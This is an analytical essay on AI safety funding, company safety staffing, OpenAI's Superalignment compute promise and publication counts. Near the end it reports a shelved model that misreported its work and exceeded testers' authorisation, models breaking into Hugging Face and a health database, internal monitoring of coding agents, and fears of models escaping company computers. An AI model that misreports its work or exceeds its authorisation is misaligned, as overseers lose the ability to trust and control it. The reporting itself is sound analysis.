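Muehlhauser was recruiting when he wrote this, and 80,000 Hours, which makes the same case, gets most of its money from Coefficient. One reader of his post, the writer Scott Alexander, wasn't persuaded and named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to give away millions based on fairly simple judgements, and asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if that works.

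Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation might still lack money because it wants other donors, its next project doesn't meet Coefficient's standard, or Coefficient hasn't had time to look at its latest plans. He also said that his team now spends much of its time on "active" grantmaking, which means spotting a gap, designing an organisation to fill it and persuading someone to run it. This takes far longer than reading applications.

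This answers Alexander's question but weakens the original claim. An organisation that wants other donors is still short of money, even if it isn't short of Coefficient's money. Coefficient made the same point when it called for more funders in 2025. Part of the shortage of grantmakers also comes from how carefully Coefficient chooses to investigate grants. It could spend faster by accepting more bad ones. Whether it should depends on how much the extra care improves its grants, and outsiders have little evidence on that.

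Marcus Abramovitch, another reader, projected McAleese's count forward to 1,400 people and divided by 50 grantmakers. That gave each grantmaker 28 people, or about three organisations of ordinary size, which didn't seem to him like much to keep track of. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that he should instead count everyone who could be working on safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced. He argued that if good projects are scarcer than money, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves. He has a point, particularly since a person who can spot a gap and design an organisation to fill it may be the kind of founder the field lacks.

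Small grants by trusted individuals are one way to avoid the queue. *Regranting in 2026* describes a grant that paid for five weeks of a researcher's time when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Such grants cost little, but we can't tell from a list of successes how many others achieved nothing.

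In policy work, the main shortage is of organisations. Anton Leicht argues in *The Flood* that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and that most of them use similar tactics. Giving those groups much more money could provoke their opponents and put politicians off AI safety. Safety researchers run less risk of a backlash, but their funders could also end up expanding only the few research groups they already know.

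### Compute and access to unreleased models

Donors can buy compute, so for most experiments a shortage of chips is a shortage of money. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. It suggests, for example, training a model to defend computer systems better without making it much better at attacking them.

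Money still limits experiments that require training a new frontier model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to computing power and data centres. Even $4 billion a year would be less than half a percent of that, though the commitments presumably run for many years. Outside researchers will have to do most of this work on smaller models or with a company's help.

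Access is the one limit that more money does little to ease. A well-funded nonprofit with excellent staff still can't test an unreleased model if its developer refuses. After the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Philanthropy had paid for staff who could do the analysis, but they still needed OpenAI to give them access.

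Companies can also control what outsiders say after getting access and what staff may tell them. In November, 80,000 Hours (2026) said that METR's report on how far Anthropic's AI was helping to build its successor had been redacted, and complained of "fresh clauses gagging staff" at AI companies. Donors can fund advocacy for a law that could require access, but this is a slow way to get it.

### If the shares fall

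All this assumes that the money arrives. Canelakes calculates that the estimated value of Anthropic's fund and its employees' giving fell by $12 billion between the company's first day of trading and the following Monday. That is about twelve times what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in all of 2026. Technology companies in general were also having a difficult time. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) notes that the Nasdaq index had lost more than 11% since early October.

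Austin Chen raises the possibility of a worse fall in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), a list he wrote for a strategy meeting in October and published the next month with comments from about five people. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter said that Claude put the chance at 10% and that their own guess would have been higher. An 80% fall would cut the $144 billion in Anthropic's fund and employee giving to about $29 billion.

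A 10% chance of losing 80% of the money is an expected loss of only 8%. But an organisation that has hired 50 people on the promise of next year's grant would still be in trouble if the 80% loss happened. Other donors might not make up the difference. Chen suspects that the field's older funders, including Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient, also have much of their wealth in AI.

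One of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. This is partly right, because a crash that slowed capabilities research would give safety researchers more time. But a company's shares can also collapse because a competitor has overtaken it or a government has shut it down, and the danger from AI could then be as great as before.

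### Who pays the people who scrutinise the companies

The same dependence on share prices creates a conflict of interest. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". For example, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models might get most of its budget from people who own Anthropic shares. If it plainly reports an alarming finding, the shares may fall, and so may next year's grant. This gives the nonprofit a reason to soften its report even if nobody asks it to.

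Coefficient already has close ties to Anthropic, though Berger told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who founded Coefficient, were early investors in Anthropic. KSL reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. That removes one personal motive, but the nonprofit's wealth presumably still rises and falls with Anthropic's. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that other donors supplied over $200 million of Coefficient's giving in 2025. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the total at over $1 billion, so the couple still supplied roughly four-fifths.

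Redwood's work for OpenAI suggests that rivalry between companies may help a little, since a nonprofit with money from an Anthropic investor has no financial reason to go easy on OpenAI, though it might have a reason to be too harsh. A better protection would be for donors to sell their shares as soon as they can, so that a bad report about Anthropic no longer shrinks the fund, then spread the money across other investments and promise grants for several years at a time. For now, most employees and founders aren't allowed to sell.

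The conflict is worst for groups that want AI companies to stop. On the day Anthropic listed, protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. A group campaigning for that ban would be asking Anthropic's shareholders to pay for something that could make their shares worth far less. Some shareholders might still donate, but such a group would be wise to look for money elsewhere.

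### Spare money in a small field

If money is no longer the main shortage, a donor can do more by funding whatever produces supervisors and founders than by adding to the budgets of groups that can't hire. Likewise, someone with the experience to supervise research should probably do that rather than earn a high salary elsewhere and donate it.

The usual way of scoring neglectedness does not show this difference. 80,000 Hours bases its score on whichever is more plentiful, money or staff, so a tenfold rise in spending can make a field look more crowded even if finding someone to run a project is as hard as before.

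A surplus of money is also very weak evidence that the field is large enough. Coefficient's planned AI safety spending for 2026 is about 1% of the $107 billion that Anthropic raised in its listing and the private share sale alongside it. A shortage of supervisors could leave half of Coefficient's money unspent even if safety groups needed ten times as many researchers as they have.

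## How much staff and compute AI companies give to safety

The big AI companies could outspend every donor to safety research. People who call the field tiny and people who think most of its work goes uncounted disagree first about whether the companies actually do so. The companies don't publish how many people and chips they assign to safety, so outsiders rely on LinkedIn profiles, survey answers and former employees. Publishing those figures would settle much of the argument.

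### The Glass.ai count

Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, turned to the firm in March 2026 after the companies declined to answer her questions about staffing.

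According to the full column, which Mint reprinted, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people whose work involved safety, such as keeping AI tools in line with human values, making them secure or preventing them from driving users into psychosis. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, the firm also included safety fellows on temporary contracts, people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for finding faults in a system) and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff".

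These choices lead to both overcounting and undercounting. Most people who collect bug bounties don't work for the company that pays them, and a fellow may leave within a few months. But a search will miss researchers who have no public profile. A title like "member of technical staff" also doesn't show whether someone trains models or tests them for deception, and Olson doesn't explain how Glass.ai told the two apart.

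OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but declined to give better ones. xAI didn't reply. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for Anthropic "materially understates" how many people have a day job reducing risks from advanced AI. It added that safety was part of all its key teams and not "siloed into one function".

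Safety staff are hard to count if safety work is spread across every team, but Anthropic knows what it hired people to do and could have said how many have reducing risk as their main job. It may have had ordinary reasons not to, such as making it harder for rival companies to recruit them. But if its safety staff had been several times larger than a columnist had reported, it would have had an obvious reason to publish the number. Its reply is therefore decent evidence that the columnist's figure of 119 was too low, but weak evidence that it was far too low.

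The 3.4% is a poor measure of how much of the companies' research concerns safety, because the 11,000 employees include lawyers, recruiters and a growing number of salespeople. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Hiring salespeople lowers the share of staff who work on safety even if no one leaves safety research. If only a third of the 11,000 did AI research and engineering, the 373 would be equal to about 10% of that group. This is close to the ratio of 1 to 10 that 80,000 Hours' figures imply for alignment and frontier AI researchers, though some of the 373 do no research.

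Olson also argues that technology companies get a lot of good publicity from very few staff, and gives two examples. One person wrote most of the 84-page constitution that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, and a core team of roughly a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that won Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind a Nobel Prize. The second example also suggests that a few hundred people could achieve a lot in safety. However, protein folding had a clear test of success, which alignment lacks, so it was easier for a small team to tell when it was making progress.

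### Why McAleese's figures are so much lower

McAleese's headcount of the whole field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, gives Anthropic 40 full-time equivalents, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, a total of 85. Glass.ai's total is more than four times as high, and its figure for Anthropic is three times as high. The gap is wider for the other companies, where Glass.ai counts 254 people and McAleese counts 45, though Glass.ai's figure also includes xAI.

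Most of the gap arises because McAleese counted full-time technical teams whose research he could find, while Glass.ai looked for individuals with a public connection to safety of almost any kind. Glass.ai would probably count an engineer who builds the filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas, but McAleese probably wouldn't unless her team also published research. Both would count an interpretability researcher, and neither would count a product engineer who spends one day a week making a chatbot less prone to flattery.

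Some of the remaining difference arose because the companies kept hiring between the two counts. McAleese also acknowledged that his counts might be out of date because the companies were growing so fast. His figure of 15 people for OpenAI is the least plausible of the three. A single OpenAI safety team had about 25 people in 2024, and late in 2025 the company listed seven subteams and projects in technical safety research, which would have had about two people each if his figure were right.

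Replacing McAleese's 85 with Glass.ai's 373 raises his total for technical safety from 604 to 892, which is within the range of 600 to 1,200 that readers' corrections to his work had already suggested. The true number of researchers could be lower, because some of the 373 do security or product work, or higher, if the companies are right that Glass.ai missed many people. If returns are logarithmic, one more researcher would be worth about a third less at the larger total than at McAleese's. That difference is large enough to matter to donors, but too small to make a neglected field crowded.

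### The number that companies won't give

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, it asked companies to list their technical safety teams and the number of full-time-equivalent researchers and engineers on each, counting everybody once. It also asked them to distinguish work on the immediate safety of products, such as preventing jailbreaks, from forward-looking research, such as interpretability. Full answers would have cleared up most of the confusion between McAleese's count and Glass.ai's. The institute had asked the same thing for the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

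| Company | Answer for the Winter 2025 edition | Answer for the Summer 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 20 to 30 people in its evaluation, safety and post-training teams | More than 10 people in its Safety Center |
| OpenAI | Two leaders and seven subteams or projects, no number | Two leaders and eight subteams or projects, no number |
| Anthropic | Names of teams, no number | Names of teams, no number |
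| Meta | Did not return the survey | Names of teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No answer to this question | No answer to this question |
| xAI | No answer to this question | Did not return the survey |

Z.ai, a Chinese company, was the only one to give a number. Its safety staff may not have shrunk between the two editions, because the earlier answer covered three teams, including one that does post-training, the stage in which developers shape a trained model's behaviour, while the later answer gave only a minimum for one team. Z.ai described that team's work as immediate product safety, so no company in the 2026 edition gave a number for the research that matters most to people worried about superintelligence.

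The blanks mean different things. OpenAI and Anthropic have safety teams but prefer not to say how large they are. At xAI, the institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". Glass.ai included xAI in its search, but outsiders can't tell how many of the 373, if any, worked there.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

Compute is even harder to estimate from outside than staff numbers, for which LinkedIn profiles offer some evidence. OpenAI made the most specific public promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over the following four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary written soon afterwards,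 called the promise "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower", though its author was deeply sceptical of the team's plan.

The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. People often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which overstates the promise because a fast-growing AI company soon has much more. The promise was also vague about timing. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth.

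To illustrate the difference, suppose OpenAI's compute could do 100 units of work in the first year and doubled every year after that, to 200, 400 and then 800. All the percentages in the promise refer to the original 100.

| Reading of the promise | Units for the team in each year | Share of all compute in year 1 | Share in year 4 | Share over the four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
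| 5% every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Even on the most generous reading, the team gets about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute over the whole period. If OpenAI had expanded faster than assumed here, the team's share would be smaller in every year after the first.

Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the company's regular budget, which executives reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious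 ideas.

The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning, which would make the shortage harder to blame on a personal quarrel.

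If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise. This is hard to rule out because OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year, when Sutskever and Leike left. But if OpenAI had intended to provide most of the compute later, it would have had little reason to keep refusing small requests in the meantime. The vague wording also meant that OpenAI could fall far behind without anyone being able to say when it had missed a target.

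Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and writing that the company had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They said OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was building and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. That approach was defensible, but OpenAI had promised the compute for something other than testing current models.

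The end of the team also shows how little we can learn from a headcount. OpenAI reassigned the 25 or so remaining members to other parts of the company. If they all went on doing safety work, the number of safety staff didn't change, even though the team, its leaders and its claim on compute were gone. A staff count would record Sutskever's departure as the loss of one person, but Kahn's sources said he had been the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for chips. More than a year later, in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety capacity.

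### What would count as safety compute now

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors the coding agents its staff use. One of its most capable reasoning models, set to maximum effort, reads each agent's whole conversation, including its reasoning and tool use. The model raises an alert if the agent seems to be acting against the user's wishes or company rules. Anthropic has promised to keep logs of all critical AI development inside the company and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

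Monitoring of this kind may use a great deal of compute and can catch real problems, but it isn't research. A company that counted monitoring could truthfully say that a tenth of its compute went to safety, even if its alignment researchers couldn't get enough chips for one large experiment that year. Anyone who makes a promise like OpenAI's will have to say whether monitoring counts towards it.

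The share of compute will also become more important if AI systems do more of the research. OpenAI lists "Automating Alignment" among its safety projects. Ten people directing thousands of AI agents might run more experiments than a hundred people working without them, but Glass.ai's headcount would still be ten.

### Help for researchers outside the companies

Companies also support some safety research by people they don't employ, which is one of the index's indicators. Anthropic pays and mentors fellows for four months at a time. Researchers can apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for credits to use their models, usually worth $1,000 at Anthropic and up to $1,000 at OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent research. The index also lists a Google DeepMind safety research fund that gives out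 $5 million to $15 million a year, but that figure comes from a third-party website, not the company. The index lists no safety grants or formal mentoring for outsiders at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, although several of these companies release models that anyone can download and study.

None of these sums is large compared with the more than $400 million that Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. A student can use a thousand dollars of credits to ask a model many questions, but it won't pay for serious training experiments. Many researchers want such funding. When OpenAI offered $2 million for independent research on AI and mental health, it received more than 1,000 applications, which works out to less than $2,000 per applicant.

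In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, said it would invest at least $1 billion over the following 12 months, with what it calls AI resilience as a core focus. The term covers independent testing, industry standards and foundational safety research. In its answer to the institute, OpenAI didn't say how much is for research. If a tenth of the $1 billion went to that research, it would be more than thirteen times what OpenAI has promised the Alignment Project.

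Adding this outside support to the companies' own staff may count some people twice. Glass.ai counted fellows on temporary contracts as company safety staff, while the institute lists Anthropic's fellowship as support for outside researchers.

### How much say safety staff have

A company can employ many safety researchers and still ignore them. The institute's grades for "existential safety" are some evidence of whether this happens, though weaker evidence than their severity suggests. They cover a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of its own models, its safety research and its support for outsiders. A panel of seven gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The panel found that none of the top three had an explicit strategy. They scored higher than the rest because they had supported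 outsiders and published more research. Anthropic had published 46 papers since 2023, and xAI had published none.

The reviewers judged whether the companies' plans are adequate to the danger, so a company could get a D+ with 50 safety researchers or 500. Small changes in the grades are also hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition, but the panel's membership changed between editions, and the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

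Changes to the companies' own rules are more informative. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 2026 version commits Anthropic to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. In its first framework, Google DeepMind said it "would" put a model on hold in certain conditions. In the second it said it might, and the latest contains no such commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop developing a model with one to develop it "with mitigations". OpenAI's executives can override its Safety Advisory Group and may relax the company's requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar protections.

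The companies defend these changes by arguing that if one developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, as Anthropic says of its new policy. But safety staff could cite the old rules when a test went badly. Under the new ones, they have to persuade executives, who are also thinking about their competitors.

In September 2026, OpenAI's executives held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had confirmed it would not release the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, explains that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in tests. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it went beyond what testers had authorised without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety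 systems, said that safety always involves "a trade-off" and that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. A week earlier, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools.

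The cancellation is better evidence of influence than any headcount, because OpenAI gave up something valuable. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and it announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference. The cancellation also counts against former employees' complaint, which Olson reported in March, that they had rarely seen safety concerns hold a model back.

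Even so, this was a relatively easy case for the safety staff. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is a bad product, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. The company was also under heavy scrutiny after two of its models had broken into Hugging Face and another had got into an Australian health database. The safety staff's influence would face a much harder test if customers loved a model and only people who study rare catastrophes were worried about it.

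A company that cancels a model's release may still use the model internally. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their safety tests of an earlier model only after OpenAI's staff were already using it widely. If the main worry is that a model might sabotage research or escape from the company's computers, the danger begins with internal use, and deciding whether to release the model comes too late to prevent that danger.

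Resignations also offer evidence about what safety staff can achieve. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026. He wrote in a farewell note quoted by Mint that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI earlier that year and warned that the company was designing its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI by May 2024, said he had gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly.

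People who resign are an unrepresentative sample, since colleagues who are content with their influence mostly stay and say nothing. But Kahn reports that until May 2024 OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company or mentioned the agreement. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its exit papers. Anyone who left OpenAI before May 2024 had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so more people probably had complaints than made them public. The public complaints also came disproportionately from people in a position to know. Leike and Sharma had both run safety teams, and Leike's complaint about compute matched what other people told Kahn.

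### What the companies could disclose

Staff numbers are the most obvious gap in what companies publish. Companies also don't disclose how many of their safety staff do research and how many run filters and monitors, how much compute the researchers ask for and how much they get, or how often executives overrule them. None of the index's 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget or its compute. Olson cites a Stanford study from late 2025 which suggested that AI companies had become more secretive in general.

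Companies have some reason for this secrecy, because a rival that knew how many chips each team gets could work out a good deal about the company's next model. But the percentage of compute that goes to safety would reveal much less than the totals, and companies could publish it a year late.

The most useful figure might be the share of safety researchers' compute requests that the company granted. It would have shown the Superalignment team's difficulties within months, without anyone having to decide what 20% meant. But it would be easy to manipulate, because researchers who expect a refusal ask for less or stop asking. An outside auditor would have to read the records and interview the researchers, and the company would have to let them speak freely.

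## What published papers show about companies and universities

AI companies don't disclose their staffing and compute figures, but anyone can count the papers they publish. Papers are also the best evidence on universities, because their safety researchers often work in departments that aren't on any list of AI safety organisations. In three large counts, the share of papers about safety ranged from 0.3% to 17%. Most of that difference comes from which papers the researchers included and how they defined safety.

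### All AI research, with a broad definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracks published research worldwide. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, about 45,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Annual output roughly quadrupled over that period, but the rest of AI research grew too.

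ETO counts research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes alignment as well as explainability, biased data, resistance to attack and the training of people who use AI. A paper on unfair credit scores would count, as would one on why a medical scanner's software fails on images from a new machine. Most work on privacy doesn't count, nor does work that only makes a model more accurate. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, among the topics that stood out in the previous year's data.

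Staff could not read every article, so they labelled a sample by hand and used it to test simple rules, many based on keywords. They kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%, used those to label a much larger set of articles, and trained a model on that set. The model then classified every AI article in ETO's collection that had an English title or abstract. It sometimes flags papers that have little to do with safety, and ETO treats all its totals as estimates.

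The latest figures cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 in all. ETO doesn't give an updated figure for safety's share of AI research, but its data allow a rough estimate. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles in total, of which just under 3% were on safety.

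| University or institute | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Company | Safety articles, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | Google | 363 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | Microsoft | 326 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | IBM | 241 |
| MIT | 452 | Amazon | 194 |
| Stanford | 445 | Tencent | 162 |
| UC Berkeley | 412 | Alibaba | 125 |
| Georgia Tech | 358 | Meta | 124 |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | Robert Bosch | 93 |

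Nvidia (83) and Baidu (76) complete the top ten companies. Together the ten account for at most 3% of safety articles, so by this definition the field is overwhelmingly academic. Company papers get more attention, though. A third of Google's were among the 10% most cited for their year, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

The list includes Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This is partly because the definition of safety research is broad enough to include work such as making a car's vision system reliable in fog. It may also be because of where the two AI companies publish. Anthropic puts much of its research on its own website, and OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research used for another of the counts, contained no Anthropic papers.

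### Three conferences, with a narrower definition

In July 2026 researchers published a count of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class covered misalignment and the dangers of frontier models. The other classes were reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities, which included everything else. The safety class therefore excludes much of what ETO calls safety.

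| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety | Papers on any subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

From 2019 to 2024, the period ETO's latest figures cover, safety made up 1.9% of these conference papers, or 585 papers. ETO's share is similar, at 2% or 3%, but it represents about 56,000 papers, almost a hundred times as many. Far more papers meet ETO's looser definition of safety, and its much larger collection also contains far more papers of every other kind, so the two percentages are close.

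The definition matters even more when we compare papers from the same conferences. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on the state of AI, uses keywords to find papers on privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. These made up about 8% of papers at each of the three conferences in 2025, almost the same share as in 2019. Frontier safety made up 0.3% of the papers in 2019, so the share for "responsible AI" was more than twenty times as large.

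One share grew 25-fold while the other stayed flat. Fairness and privacy were already established subjects in 2019, whereas large language models were new and few people were studying their dangers. Some of the growth may come from researchers applying old interests to new models. For example, someone who altered pixels to fool image classifiers in 2019 might have worked on getting chatbots to drop their refusals in 2025, and a classifier that identifies frontier safety papers is more likely to count the second project. In Stanford HAI's own security and safety category, which covers six conferences, the number of papers rose about fourfold, from 162 in 2019 to 641 in 2025, while the narrower count rose more than eightyfold. The growth is real on either measure, but the 25-fold rise in share probably exaggerates how much new effort went in.

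### Eleven institutions, with shared credit

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest shares. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. They took most of the papers from OpenAlex and added research from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "testing" and "trust", then had a language model check the matches. That left 1,178 papers on what they call safety and reliability, which covers harms at any stage of a product's life.

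Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so the researchers used fractional counting. An institution's total is

F = Σ (its authors on the paper ÷ all authors on the paper)

where the sum runs over every paper in the sample. Suppose a paper has three authors at Stanford, one at MIT and one at Google DeepMind. Stanford gets 0.6 of a paper and the other two get 0.2 each, which adds up to one. ETO's *Documentation* describes the alternative, whole counting, in which all three institutions would get a full paper. Whole counting shows how many projects an institution had a hand in, but adding up the totals counts joint papers several times.

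| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, whole counting | 795 | 383 |
| All generative AI papers, whole counting | 6,899 | 2,540 |
| Safety share | 12% | 15% |
| Safety papers, fractional counting | 438 | 255 |
| All generative AI papers, fractional counting | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety share | 12% | 17% |

An appendix to the paper lists fractional totals of 3,140 and 1,272 for "all" generative AI papers, but those totals exclude the safety papers. Dividing the safety paper counts by them gives 14% and 20%, which overstates safety's share.

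These shares are several times ETO's because the papers counted were more likely to be about safety. Most of the current worry about AI concerns language models, and the eleven institutions include the companies with the best-known safety teams. ETO's total includes those 200,000 medical articles, few of which are probably about AI safety.

The keyword search probably missed some papers, since a paper on deception or jailbreaks reached the language model only if its abstract contained one of the listed words. Another weakness is that fractional counting gives every author equal credit. If a company researcher suggests an idea to nine students and supervises them for a year, the company gets credit for a tenth of the paper. In the conference data, Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the safety papers but led only 42, which suggests that such arrangements are common.

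### Does little happen in companies and universities?

Whether the biggest companies neglect safety research depends on whether we look at shares or totals. Strauss and colleagues found that the five companies they studied gave safety a larger share of their papers than the six universities did. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the universities, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had far more citations for safety work than any university. But the five companies, which are among the richest research organisations in the world, together published only 255 safety papers in just over five years, or about 50 a year.

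The totals are smaller if only work on extreme risks counts. The Future of Life Institute keeps a list of company publications that might help to avert large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. For January 2023 to May 2026, it lists 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. For those last four, the old claim that safety research is neglected still holds, at least for published work. Google's total varies widely by source, from 363 in ETO's figures to 107 in the conference data and 40 in the institute's list, though the three also cover different years.

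The claim fails most clearly for universities. The conference count included a search of each safety paper for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the frontier developers. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text had one. Papers without a tie therefore grew from 4 to 804, about 85% of the total increase. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the ties, too few to change this result. Most of the growth came from people whom a count of AI safety organisations would not include, as Leech suggested in 2020 with the overlap model.

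Philanthropy directly funded little of this research. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of roughly 2,300 papers, more than any other charitable funder. The Long-Term Future Fund is next, with 10.

The 804 papers may not address the worst risks. The classifier scored how central safety was to each paper, but the researchers didn't try to score how much a paper would reduce the risk of extinction, because they found language models bad at judging it and people inconsistent. The figures are consistent with Shlegeris's view that focused groups do most of the valuable work, but they do show that academics are working on the subject.

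### Popular topics and missing ones

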